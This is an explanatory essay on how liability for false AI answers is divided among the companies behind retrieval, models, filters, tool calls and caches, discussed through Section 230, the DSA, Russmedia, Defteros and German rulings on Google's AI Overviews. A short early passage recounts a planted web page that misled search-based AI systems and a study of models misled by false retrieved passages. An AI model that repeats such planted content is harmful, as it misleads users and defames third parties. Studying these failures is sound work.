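# Where an AI System Ends: Responsibility for Outputs Shaped by Retrieval, Tools, Caches and Filters

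## The parts of an AI answer and the question of who answers for it

An AI system is a working product built around a model, a trained network that turns an input into text or into requests to other software. The two are easy to confuse because a chat window shows only one speaker. Several companies are usually involved in the system. One trains the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, others supply search results, safety filters or links to business software, and the company whose name is on the product combines these parts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and traced such relationships through more than 13,000 public documents to about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals, so a person harmed by an AI answer may be unable to find out who contributed to it.

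Courts and regulators then have to decide which of these companies only carried someone else's material and which contributed something of their own. US and EU law already had rules for making this distinction, written mostly for internet access companies, web hosts and search engines. Applying those rules to AI requires knowing fairly exactly what each part of the system does to an answer.

### One request, layer by layer

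Users ask questions through the interface, the application they see. Its maker decides what users can ask for and whether answers come with links to sources, a date, a warning, or nothing else. The interface may also add saved preferences or earlier conversations to a question, which can change the answer without the user noticing. The company that sells the product usually runs the interface, though a firm that buys an assistant for its staff may adapt it.

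Software then adds the system instructions, standing text that sets the model's role, preferred sources and answer length. An instruction to answer in one sentence can make the model leave out a caveat. The product's developer writes most of this text, within limits set by the model's maker. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. Developers and users can override defaults such as tone, but not the hard rules. They can override the default of truthfulness only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the scheme and notes that it covers the model, not the whole product.

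An input filter checks the text next. Cloud companies that rent out models often run this layer, and their customers choose some of the settings. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service in which separate classification models score each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A prompt that scores over the limit produces an error instead of an answer. Optional classifiers check for attempts to trick the model. If the filtering service fails, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the customer's software has to check for. Other filters rewrite the text, such as the one in Amazon's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, which can replace a person's name with a generic tag before the model receives the prompt.

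Many systems also perform retrieval, which means they fetch outside documents and place them in the model's input before it answers. On the open web, a search company commonly supplies a list of addresses, and the system then downloads the pages, which strangers wrote. The orchestrator, the software that runs the model in a loop and chooses what enters its input, picks the passages. A single false page can make the answer false. The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain posted an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website, with Germain in first place, and within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

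It is harder to measure how strongly retrieved text influences a model's answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested two now outdated models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on questions they had answered correctly from training alone, giving them three passages to read before they answered again. With three passages from Wikipedia, which should have helped, GPT-4o went wrong in 38% of cases and Llama in 42%. With three false passages, both went wrong in 56% to 57% of cases, an increase of only 15 to 19 points, on samples of 74 and 49 questions. Because the models so often went wrong even with the Wikipedia passages, a wrong answer after retrieval is weak evidence that the retrieved page was wrong.

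The model can change any of the wording. It can combine two sources, drop a condition, or write a sentence that isn't on any page it has read. Its developer trains it, and either the developer or a cloud company runs it. The same model may serve thousands of products whose makers had no part in the training.

If the system is an agent, the model can also issue a tool call, a structured request that makes other software fetch data or take an action. A common format for these requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In its release announcement of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange:

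1. A server, under the control of whoever offers the tools, publishes a list with each tool's name, its description and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model picks a tool from the list.
3. A client program inside the user's application sends the server the tool's name and the arguments, for example a weather tool and "New York".
4. The server does the work and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The model may then answer or call another tool.

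The user's application has most of the control over this exchange. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it keeps the full conversation, grants permissions and enforces consent, while each server receives only the context it needs. (The protocol's term for this application is "host", which is unrelated to the legal term for a party that stores information for its users.) A server may therefore receive an order to cancel a contract without any information about the reason. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call but doesn't require it, using "should" rather than the "must" of its binding requirements. Engineers use the term "agentic stack" for all the layers through which an agent plans and acts, which often have several owners.

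An output filter, often part of the same service that checked the question, then checks the draft answer. Microsoft's filter normally withholds an entire answer that fails. But if a product streams the answer as the model writes it, the user keeps the text shown before the filter triggered and never sees a qualification that would have come at the end. AWS's filter can mask single items inside an answer. It does not examine the arguments a model passes to a tool or the results that come back, so it does not check the actions a system takes through its tools.

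Finally, a response cache may store the finished answer and return it when a new request is the same or similar. This skips both the search and the model, which saves time and money. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between AI products and model developers, matches whole requests exactly by default. According to Cloudflare's *Caching*, customers have to switch the feature on and can set how long answers are kept, from 60 seconds to a month. Microsoft offers a cache that matches by meaning, and says the customer sets how close two prompts have to be. It warns that the method can return answers that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe for the current request".

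Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, measured both of the obvious dangers. To test for mistaken identity they picked out 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, of the kind that asks for the prices of two iPhone models. Similarity alone would have treated all 20 pairs as matches, and an added check on names caught 15. To deal with ageing, they gave each class of question a half-life *h* and estimated the probability that a stored answer has gone stale after time *t* as

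1 − 2^(−1.5*t*/*h*),

where "stale" means that at least one of the source pages has changed. Their system reuses an answer only while this probability is 10% or less. Corporate facts have a half-life of 16 days in their data, and financial and news facts one of 15 hours. Whether a company is insolvent could plausibly belong to either class. The formula would keep the answer for about 39 hours if it counts as a corporate fact, and for about 90 minutes if it counts as financial news. Most changes to a page are harmless (only about a third of those that Mansoor and colleagues checked affected the answer), but somebody has to choose the limit, and in Cloudflare's and Microsoft's services it is the customer.

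### A supplier check that goes wrong

An invented case puts all these layers to work. A manufacturer uses an AI assistant to check its suppliers before it renews their contracts. Six companies supply the components:

| Company | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Software vendor | The assistant, under the vendor's own name: interface, system instructions and orchestrator |
| Model developer | The model |
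| Search company | The retrieved pages |
| Filter company | The input and output filters |
| Gateway company | The response cache |
| Contract-software company | The tool through which the assistant can read, renew and cancel contracts |

An employee asks about a haulage company that has carried the manufacturer's goods for years. The assistant replies that the haulier is insolvent, which is false, and the haulier loses the manufacturer's business. The case has five variants.

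- **The false page.** A trade-news site wrongly reported that the haulier had gone under. The search company returned the page near the top of its results, and the model summarised it accurately.
- **The merged companies.** Every retrieved page was accurate. One described the haulier, another described an insolvent firm with a similar name, and the model wrote about them as a single company.
- **The outdated answer.** On Monday the assistant relied on a mistaken insolvency notice. The publisher corrected the notice on Tuesday, and an employee whose question bypassed the cache got a corrected answer. On Wednesday the cache returned Monday's version to somebody else.
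- **The deleted sentence.** The model wrote that a company of this name was insolvent, and added that its registration number did not match the haulier's. The output filter had orders to remove any sentence with an identification number in it, and deleted the second sentence.
- **The cancelled contract.** The model merged the two companies, and this time the assistant also had permission to act. It sent a well-formed request to the contract software, which cancelled the haulier's contract. Nobody at the manufacturer saw a request for confirmation.

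The Microsoft and AWS filters block, mask or cut short an answer, so the example of the deleted sentence assumes a cruder filter than theirs. But the employee would also miss the caveat if a streamed answer were cut off before reaching it.

### Cause, immunity, liability and regulatory duty

If the haulier complains that "the AI company is responsible", the complaint may mean any of four things, and a company can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another.

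It may mean that the company caused the false answer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution of party *p* = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had *p*'s decisions dropped out and the rest stayed the same).

In the false-page example, the false answer would almost certainly not have appeared without the trade-news article, and probably not without the search company's choice to return that article. Both contributions are therefore close to 1, so the raw figures cannot serve as shares of the blame. Hu and colleagues count a contribution towards responsibility only where the party could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. They then scale the shares to add up to 1, with any remainder going to institutions that could have closed the gap,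 for instance through standards or monitoring. They acknowledge that nobody observes a contribution directly. An investigator would have to estimate it from logs and by re-running the system with one part changed.

Immunity determines whether a given kind of claim can succeed against a party at all. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. EU law has safe harbours, which shield an intermediary from liability if it meets set conditions. A company can have either protection even if it was an indispensable cause of the harm.

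Liability means having to pay compensation or obey a court order, and whether a party is liable depends on the claim. To win a defamation suit in the United States, the haulier would generally have to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about it to at least one other person, that the defendant bore some degree of fault, and that the statement harmed the haulier's reputation.

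A court that refuses a defendant immunity has not yet found it liable. Suppose a court holds that the answer about the merged companies was the vendor's own content, so Section 230 gives no protection. The suit continues, and the haulier must still prove each element of its claim. The vendor may still win, for example because it took reasonable care. The European safe harbours work the same way. According to the recitals of the EU's Digital Services Act, they settle when an intermediary cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. Some claims never raise the issue of immunity. If the manufacturer had no right to end the haulier's contract, the haulier can sue for breach of contract, regardless of who published the answer.

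A regulatory duty, finally, is an obligation that a public authority enforces, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists duties that include record-keeping, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. A regulator could fine a company for missing records even if every answer its product gave was true, and a company with complete paperwork may still lose a civil suit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU has separate instruments for regulation and civil liability. The AI Act gives duties to companies along the supply chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective components and software strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault.

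*Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes a register of who holds each layer, so that liability for a failure can fall on whoever controls the layer that failed. Such a register would help the haulier find the six companies, but it would be less useful where no single layer failed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, suppliers may not know what risks they have created, and some risks come only from the way the parts interact. The deleted sentence is an example of the third. The model correctly wrote that the registration numbers differed, and the filter removed that sentence as its settings required, so the manufacturer read that a solvent company was bankrupt.

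## How the law separated carriers from contributors before generative AI

A libel usually passes through several hands, so judges in defamation cases had to separate carriers from contributors long before the internet. The common law, the body of rules that English-speaking courts built up case by case, at first treated anyone who took part in passing a defamatory statement to a reader as a publisher, even if they didn't know what it said. The High Court of Australia noted in *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022) that newspaper sellers, lending libraries and even people who delivered parcels could be publishers under this rule. Courts then softened it with a defence called innocent dissemination, for people who passed material on without knowing, or having reason to know, that it contained a libel.

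In the United States this left three categories, which depend on how much control a company has over the content. A publisher, such as a newspaper, chooses and edits what it prints, and is liable for a reader's letter much as the reader is. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. A carrier, such as a telephone company, connects whoever wants to talk and ordinarily isn't liable for what they say.

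### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

CompuServe sold dial-up access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. An outside company managed its journalism forum, which carried a newsletter called Rumorville. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe for libel over statements in the newsletter. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the federal district court for the Southern District of New York treated CompuServe as a distributor. The judge compared its editorial control to that of a library, bookshop or newsstand, and held that it could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statements (quoted in the case digest Internet Library). The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, so they lost without a trial. Mike Godwin, a lawyer who wrote about the case, thought other courts might follow the decision but noted that they were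 not bound by it.

In 1995 a New York state judge reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Anonymous posts on a Prodigy bulletin board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families, issued content guidelines and ran software that screened posts for offensive words. The judge held Prodigy responsible as a publisher because, as the Digital Media Law Project explains, it exercised more editorial control than CompuServe. Together, the two rulings made moderating posts legally riskier than not reviewing them, because a service that removed some bad posts was liable for those it missed, while one that reviewed none was treated as a distributor.

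Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The text, which stands in the U.S. Code under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, lists among its aims to "remove disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies". Three of its provisions matter most here:

- **Section 230(c)(1)** protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service". None of them "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider".
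- **Section 230(c)(2)** rules out liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material that the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also covers giving other people the technical means to restrict access.
- **Section 230(f)(3)** defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information that reaches people through the internet or a similar service.

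The immunity in (c)(1) covers only information provided by "another" content provider, so a company is not immune for information it created itself. Because being responsible "in part" is enough to make a company a content provider, two companies can both be content providers of the same sentence. To decide whether a service is a content provider, courts have mostly used the material contribution test, under which a service loses its immunity if it helped to make the content unlawful.

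Immunity under Section 230 does not depend on what a service knows about the content it carries. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even after being told about a defamatory post. For online services in the United States, the ruling removed distributor liability, which depends on knowledge of the defamatory material.

An AI company could argue that it provides an interactive computer service, since the definition includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or search, organise and translate it. Summarising web pages looks a lot like digesting content. Meeting the definition only makes the company eligible for immunity, however. It must also show that the information in dispute came from somebody else, which is hard to do for a sentence the model composed.

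Section 230 does not protect online services from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, among others, so a service facing a copyright claim needs a different defense.

### The safe harbours, condition by condition

In 1998, Congress enacted Section 512 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, which limits online service providers' copyright liability for four functions, each with its own conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the arrangement a "grand bargain" in which internet companies are protected from most liability and in return help copyright owners act against infringing customers.

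The EU adopted a similar scheme in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, but for illegal content of every kind. Articles 12 to 14 contained the safe harbours, and Article 15 banned general monitoring duties. The Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced these articles on 17 February 2024, according to LexisNexis' *EU Digital Services Act*. The rules moved with little change into Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Lawmakers wanted to preserve the framework but put it into a regulation, which applies directly, because member states had written and applied their national versions differently.

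| Function | Section 512: copyright only | DSA: any illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Someone else starts the transmission. The process is automatic, and the provider doesn't select the material. It picks recipients only in automatic response to a request. No copy stays open to outsiders, or lasts longer than the transmission needs. The content stays the same. | The provider doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. Any storage is automatic and brief, and serves only the transmission. |
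| Caching | Someone else put the material online, and the provider stores it automatically for later users. It leaves the content unchanged, follows the source's updating rules, respects passwords and fees, and lets usage data flow back. After a notice it removes material that the source has taken down or a court has ordered down. | Storage is automatic and temporary, and serves only to make onward transmission more efficient or secure. The provider leaves the information unchanged, respects access conditions and updating rules, and doesn't obstruct lawful collection of usage data. It acts quickly on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered removal. |
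| Hosting | The provider doesn't know of the infringement or of facts that make it apparent, or acts quickly once it does. It earns nothing directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It responds quickly to a valid notice and has a designated agent to receive notices. | The provider doesn't know of the illegal content or, for damages claims, of facts that make it apparent, or acts quickly once it does. The user isn't acting under the provider's authority or control. |
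| Links and search | The conditions on knowledge, profit and notices are those for hosting, applied to the link. | The act has no separate category. |

Providers that rely on section 512 must also have a policy for ending the accounts of repeat infringers, and must not interfere with standard technical measures for protecting works. Neither law makes a provider search its service for illegal material in general, and under both a court can still issue certain orders to a provider that owes no damages. (DSA Article 7 adds a rule for providers that look for illegal content voluntarily.)

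The conditions for protection depend on the service's function. A conduit can keep its protection even if it knows that a customer is sending something illegal, as long as it does not choose or change the material. *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services* summarizes the EU version as barring a conduit from initiating the transmission, selecting recipients or modifying the information. Article 4 also bars it from selecting the information, which matters for any system that chooses passages for a user. A host may arrange what it stores, but it must act once it knows that some of the material is illegal.

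The European Parliament and Council do not count technical changes made in transit as modifications if they leave the integrity of the information intact. Breaking a file into packets would therefore be allowed. A summary deliberately leaves out most of the original, so a company that delivers summaries would struggle to present itself as a conduit.

Search engines fit the EU scheme badly. Each safe harbour covers information from a "recipient of the service", usually a customer who sends or uploads something, but a search engine collects pages whose owners may never have dealt with it. The DSA's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, list search engines among the services that can benefit, but only so far as they qualify as conduits, caches or hosts. Whether they do is decided case by case. Paid listings are easier to classify because the recitals give paid referencing as an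 example of hosting, so a search company may have a clearer defence for an advertisement than for an unpaid result.

A company can also lose its protection because of how its service appears to users. Under Article 6(3), an online marketplace cannot use the hosting safe harbour against consumer-law liability if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, had supplied the information or product. This applies even if the marketplace had no real control. German courts apply a related concept, adoption of content, to services that visibly take responsibility for other people's material.

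### Neutrality, from keyword advertising to YouTube

The recitals of the E-Commerce Directive described the protected activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the provider neither knows about nor controls the information. The Court of Justice of the EU turned this into a test in *Google France*, its judgment of 23 March 2010. Trademark owners had complained that Google let advertisers buy their brand names as keywords. According to a later judgment in the legal database CYRILLA, whether Google could use the hosting safe harbour depended on whether its role was neutral. Neither charging for advertisements nor matching keywords to searches made the role active by itself, but helping to write an advertisement's text could.

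In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court applied the test to a marketplace. The operator loses the safe harbour if it helps sellers by promoting their offers or optimising their presentation. Even a neutral operator loses protection if it knows facts that should have made a "diligent economic operator" realise that an offer was unlawful and fails to act quickly.

A Cypriot newspaper's website was an easier case. *Case law CJEU Papasavvas civil liability for internet publishing* (Woods, 2014) quotes the court's conclusion that a newspaper publisher is not an intermediary because it generally knows and controls what it posts.

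Automated services are harder, because software can arrange millions of items without anyone at the company knowing what they are. *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) concerned music that users had uploaded to YouTube and books they had uploaded to a file-hosting service. The court held that such platforms keep the hosting safe harbour unless they play an active role that gives them knowledge of or control over the content. Indexing uploads, offering a search function and recommending videos based on a user's profile were not enough to show knowledge of specific illegal items. The European Parliament and Council wrote much the same into the DSA's recitals a year later.

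This is difficult to reconcile with *L'Oréal*. A recommendation system promotes some items over others, which is what made eBay's role active. The judgments could be reconciled if promotion counts only when it enables the operator to know or control the content of a particular item. On that reading, a company could become neutral by automating, because the less its staff see, the safer it is from liability. But under the recitals, the exemptions also don't cover information that the provider itself supplies, and automation doesn't change who supplied it.

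### Russmedia: data protection overrides the hosting safe harbour

In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which runs the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Data protection* (2025), the first Romanian court to hear the case awarded her 7,000 euros, a second ruled for Russmedia because it was merely a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

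In a conventional hosting case the hour would have decided the matter: Russmedia had not known, and acted fast when it did. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL* (2025), took another route. It started with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, under which a "controller" is anyone who alone or with others determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The unknown advertiser was a controller. So was Russmedia, for two reasons:

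1. **Purposes.** Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial ends. Its terms of use reserved the right to copy, modify, translate and remove them, and to pass them to partners, without giving a reason.
2. **Means.** The advertisement reached the public only through the marketplace. An operator that sets the presentation, duration, headings or classification of advertisements has a decisive influence on how the data in them spread.

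The court held Russmedia responsible even though it had no influence on the advertisement's content and didn't know that it was false. The court added that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility.

Before publication, a marketplace operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another GDPR exception. It must also take appropriate security measures against copying, although copying alone doesn't prove that the measures were inadequate. The operator cannot use the hosting safe harbour as a defence to a breach of these duties.

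Lawyers disagree about how much the Russmedia judgment changes. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes strict monitoring before publication and a departure from long-standing case law. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) argues that people who see the judgment as the end of the hosting privilege have misunderstood the court's reasoning. VISCHER has the stronger legal argument, because the court said that having GDPR duties does not automatically deprive an operator of the safe harbours in matters other than data protection, and it never decided whether Russmedia was neutral.

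In practice, though, a marketplace can hardly find the advertisements that contain sensitive data unless it checks all of them. The court denied that this amounts to a general monitoring obligation, which EU law forbids, but gave little explanation. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that a platform with enough control can be a controller of any personal data in its users' posts, not just sensitive data.

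The GDPR protects natural persons, so the haulier in the supplier check could not ordinarily rely on *Russmedia*, though its managing director might if the assistant's answer named her.

### Defteros: whether a link publishes the page behind it

Safe harbours matter only when there is a claim to defend against, and a defamation claim requires publication. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had represented well-known figures from the city's underworld. In 2004 prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to murder, and the following year they withdrew the charges. In 2016 he found that a Google search for his name still produced a 2004 article from the newspaper *The Age*, under the title "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The result consisted of that linked title and a short extract. Defteros claimed that the article defamed him, but not that the search result itself did. He asked Google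 to remove the result, and Google didn't.

The trial judge awarded him 40,000 Australian dollars. She compared Google to a librarian who hands over a book with a bookmark at the right page, so the reader only has to open it. The appeal court agreed and added that the search result enticed people to click. Both courts treated Google as a publisher starting seven days after it received notice.

The High Court reversed this by five votes to two, as King & Wood Mallesons' *Only the link* reports. In their joint reasons, Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson said that publication requires one party to make the defamatory material available and another to have it available to understand. *The Age* had made the article available on its own website. Google had not written it, encouraged anybody to write it, or provided the place where it appeared. The two judges compared Google to somebody who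 tells an enquirer where to buy a magazine, or even walks them to the shop. That person has not communicated what is printed in the magazine. The judges rejected a comparison with a librarian because a search produces a list and the user decides what to open.

The two judges considered Google's ability to remove the page and its income from supplying links irrelevant to whether it had published the page, though both factors count against companies elsewhere. The Court of Justice, for example, relied on Russmedia's commercial purposes when it called the company a controller.

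The High Court of Australia left open liability for some search results. The two judges accepted that a result may itself contain defamatory matter. Sookman (2022), in *Google's defamation liability*, adds that a search engine may be liable where a result entices users to click or amounts to an endorsement of the linked content. UTS (2022) also stresses that the majority's conclusions were limited and that the court delivered five separate judgments. The reasoning does not cover an AI answer that repeats an accusation in its own words, because the reader receives the accusation without opening anything.

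### One search listing, seven results

These tests measure different things, so they can give different results for the same search listing. Suppose somebody searches for the haulage company. The first result has the title "Carriers to watch this month", a harmless extract, and a link to a trade-news article. The article falsely reports that the company is insolvent, blames its managing director by name, and uses a photograph without permission. The company, the director and the photographer have each sent the search company a precise and well-supported complaint, but the search company has left the listing in place.

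| Test | What it measures | Result for the search company |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby*'s distributor standard | Editorial control, then knowledge | Exposed to the haulier's claim, because the complaint gave it reason to know |
| Section 230(c)(1) | Who supplied the information | Immune from the haulier's claim, despite the complaint |
| Section 512(d) | Knowledge, and profit combined with control | No safe harbour against the photographer after ignoring a valid notice |
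| DSA Article 4 | Selection and alteration | Probably not a conduit, because it selected and ranked the page |
| DSA Article 6 | Neutrality, then knowledge | Uncertain whether it is a host at all; if so, it lost protection by not acting on the complaints |
| The GDPR's controller test | Influence over how personal data spread | Responsible for its own processing of the director's data, with no hosting safe harbour |
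| *Defteros* | Participation in communicating the content | Not a publisher of the article |

Some of the disagreement arises because the claims differ. The photographer relies on copyright and the director on data protection, and a legislature may have good reasons to protect those interests differently. But the haulier's claim is for defamation throughout, and its prospects still range from good under *Cubby* to none under Section 230 and *Defteros*. Even those last two apply different tests, since a US court would look at where the information came from, while the Australian judges looked at whether Google had helped to communicate it.

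Under the controller test, unlike the other tests, ordinary search work counts against the company. In *Russmedia*, the Court of Justice of the EU cited its earlier finding that a search engine plays a decisive role in spreading personal data by making the data accessible in organised and aggregated form. Under the DSA's recitals, by contrast, automatic indexing and a search function do not by themselves show that a host knows of illegal content.

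If the listing's title instead reads "Haulier insolvent", the listing itself conveys the false statement, and the search company can no longer rely on *Defteros*. Section 230 still protects the company as long as it copied the title from the article, but that immunity is in doubt if the company's own software composed the title, because the words then don't come wholly from someone else.

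## Retrieval: two German rulings on Google's AI Overviews

Many Google result pages now begin with an AI Overview, a short text that a model writes from the pages the search has just found. Link symbols in the text open a box with the pages relevant to each passage, and the ordinary results follow below. *Defteros* concerned links, and its reasoning doesn't cover AI Overviews.

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I held that an AI Overview was Google's own statement and ordered the company to stop spreading false claims about two publishers. On 1 June, Berlin Regional Court II called an overview a new format for search results and dismissed a perfume distributor's trademark claim.

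### The publisher and the "scam"

The Munich case concerned a publishing house that owns twelve imprints and sells their publications through an online shop. When someone typed the shop's name into Google in January 2026, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an overview that answered the two terms as if they were a question. On 20 January the text opened with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. On 26 January the text was worded differently but again opened with "Yes", then referred to "indications" of scams.

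Both texts connected the publisher with other companies and with "subscription traps", which sign customers up for paid subscriptions without their knowledge. The first also named one of the publisher's subsidiaries. The texts described the typical features of the alleged scam and included advice on what to do about it. Their first source was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention either publisher.

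On 2 February the publishers' lawyers demanded in a letter and an email that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews omitted the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

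This case is almost exactly the merged-companies variant of the supplier check, with a real company in place of the haulier. The Regional Court Munich I (LG München I, 2026) granted an interim injunction against eight of the ten statements the parent company had challenged, and seven of the nine in the subsidiary's case. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The proceedings did not concern damages.

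### Two earlier rulings on search engines

The publishers could not rely on the GDPR, under which *Russmedia* was decided, because they are companies. They relied instead on the German law of personality rights, which protects a company's reputation as well as an individual's. A court can order anyone who interferes with such a right to stop, whether or not that person was at fault. German law distinguishes direct interferers, whose own conduct causes the harm, from indirect interferers, who contribute to harm that another person causes. A search engine that is an indirect interferer normally has to act only after somebody points the problem out.

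A search engine's liability for other people's content depends on whether it has adopted that content. A company adopts content if it has visibly taken responsibility for it. Courts judge this from the overall presentation, as a reasonable average user would see it, and are supposed to be cautious about finding adoption. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, had already ruled on search engines twice, and both Google and the publishers cited those rulings.

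The first, from May 2013, concerned autocomplete. As LG München I recounts it, the Federal Court of Justice did not regard search suggestions as purely technical, automatic and passive. The operator's own program forms word combinations from what users have typed, so the operator is in principle responsible for the suggestions. But the court saw the operator's fault as a failure to prevent harm, and asked what the operator could reasonably have prevented. As a rule, the operator must act only once it knows that a suggestion may violate someone's rights.

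The second ruling, from February 2018, concerned ordinary search results. The Federal Court of Justice held that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine operator to check whether pages are lawful before making them findable. People need search engines to cope with the amount of data on the internet, and a general duty to check would threaten the engines' existence. The operator also usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it can hardly investigate a dispute about their content. It must act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that it can recognise at first glance.

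The autocomplete ruling posed a problem for the publishers because it had treated the suggestions as the operator's own content but still made liability depend on knowledge. Even if the publishers proved that the overview contained Google's own words, they might still lose the case.

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because the overview automatically displayed third parties' information. It also argued that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and it produced bad customer reviews to show that the other statements might be true.

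### Why the overview was Google's own statement

LG München I first considered the overview's language. The overview affirmed the search terms with a "Yes", summarised the accusations, grouped them under headings and ended with advice. None of the linked pages was organised this way. The court considered this an independent treatment of the search results, in Google's own words and structure.

Taken alone, this argument would cover nearly every AI summary, since a summary always has its own wording. The law firm Grünecker raises a similar objection in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It points out that search engines have long ranked and organised information automatically, and doubts that presenting a synthesis in natural language should be enough to make the operator responsible for it.

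The court gave more weight to the content of the overview, which connected the publishers with the other companies and accused them of frequently changing their names. No linked page did either. The judges reasoned that if Google had displayed only search results, the law firm's article would probably not have appeared, and certainly not as the leading source, because it had nothing to do with the publishers.

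The judges attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. They added that Google was the AI's provider under the EU AI Act, although they didn't base the claim on it.

Responsibility was easy to assign to Google because it ran both the search and the AI function. In the supplier check, different companies control the search, the model and the software. The court's emphasis on who offers the AI to users suggests that the software vendor would be responsible, rather than the model developer. The search company only returned pages, so it would probably keep the protection of the 2018 ruling.

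The judges then explained why the reasons behind the 2018 ruling did not apply. An operator cannot easily find out whether someone else's web page is true, but it can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. An overview is also not necessary for using the internet, because a list of links already makes the amount of data manageable. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence for this.

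The court also distinguished the overview from autocomplete, because a suggested search term is part of a question, whereas the overview formulated an answer after weighing the results and evaluating their contents.

Google also argued that users can see the links, know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources themselves. The court replied with a rule from press law that a publisher is liable for a self-contained front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read only the front page. The overview, too, was understandable by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the function would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

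The court's last reason against extending the search engine rules to overviews was that doing so would leave a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over a connection that those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove. This argument is strong when the model invents the connection, but weaker when the model repeats a false statement from a website, since the victim can sue the website's owner.

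The injunction nevertheless covers more than invented claims. It includes claims that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, and that nobody could reach the publishers by telephone. LG München I accepted that these claims might have come from individual reviews on rating websites, but held that Google had adopted them because it had used the reviews to form its own statements, in words that the reviews didn't contain. Because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had the burden of showing that they were true, and reviews by unknown customers weren't enough to meet it.

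The court treated some of the accusations, including the one about dubious business practices, as opinions, which German constitutional law protects even if they are unreasonable. This opinion got little protection because it rested on a false claim about a connection with the other companies. The judges also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction. The overview therefore counted as Google's statement for the purpose of liability but did not receive the full protection of free speech.

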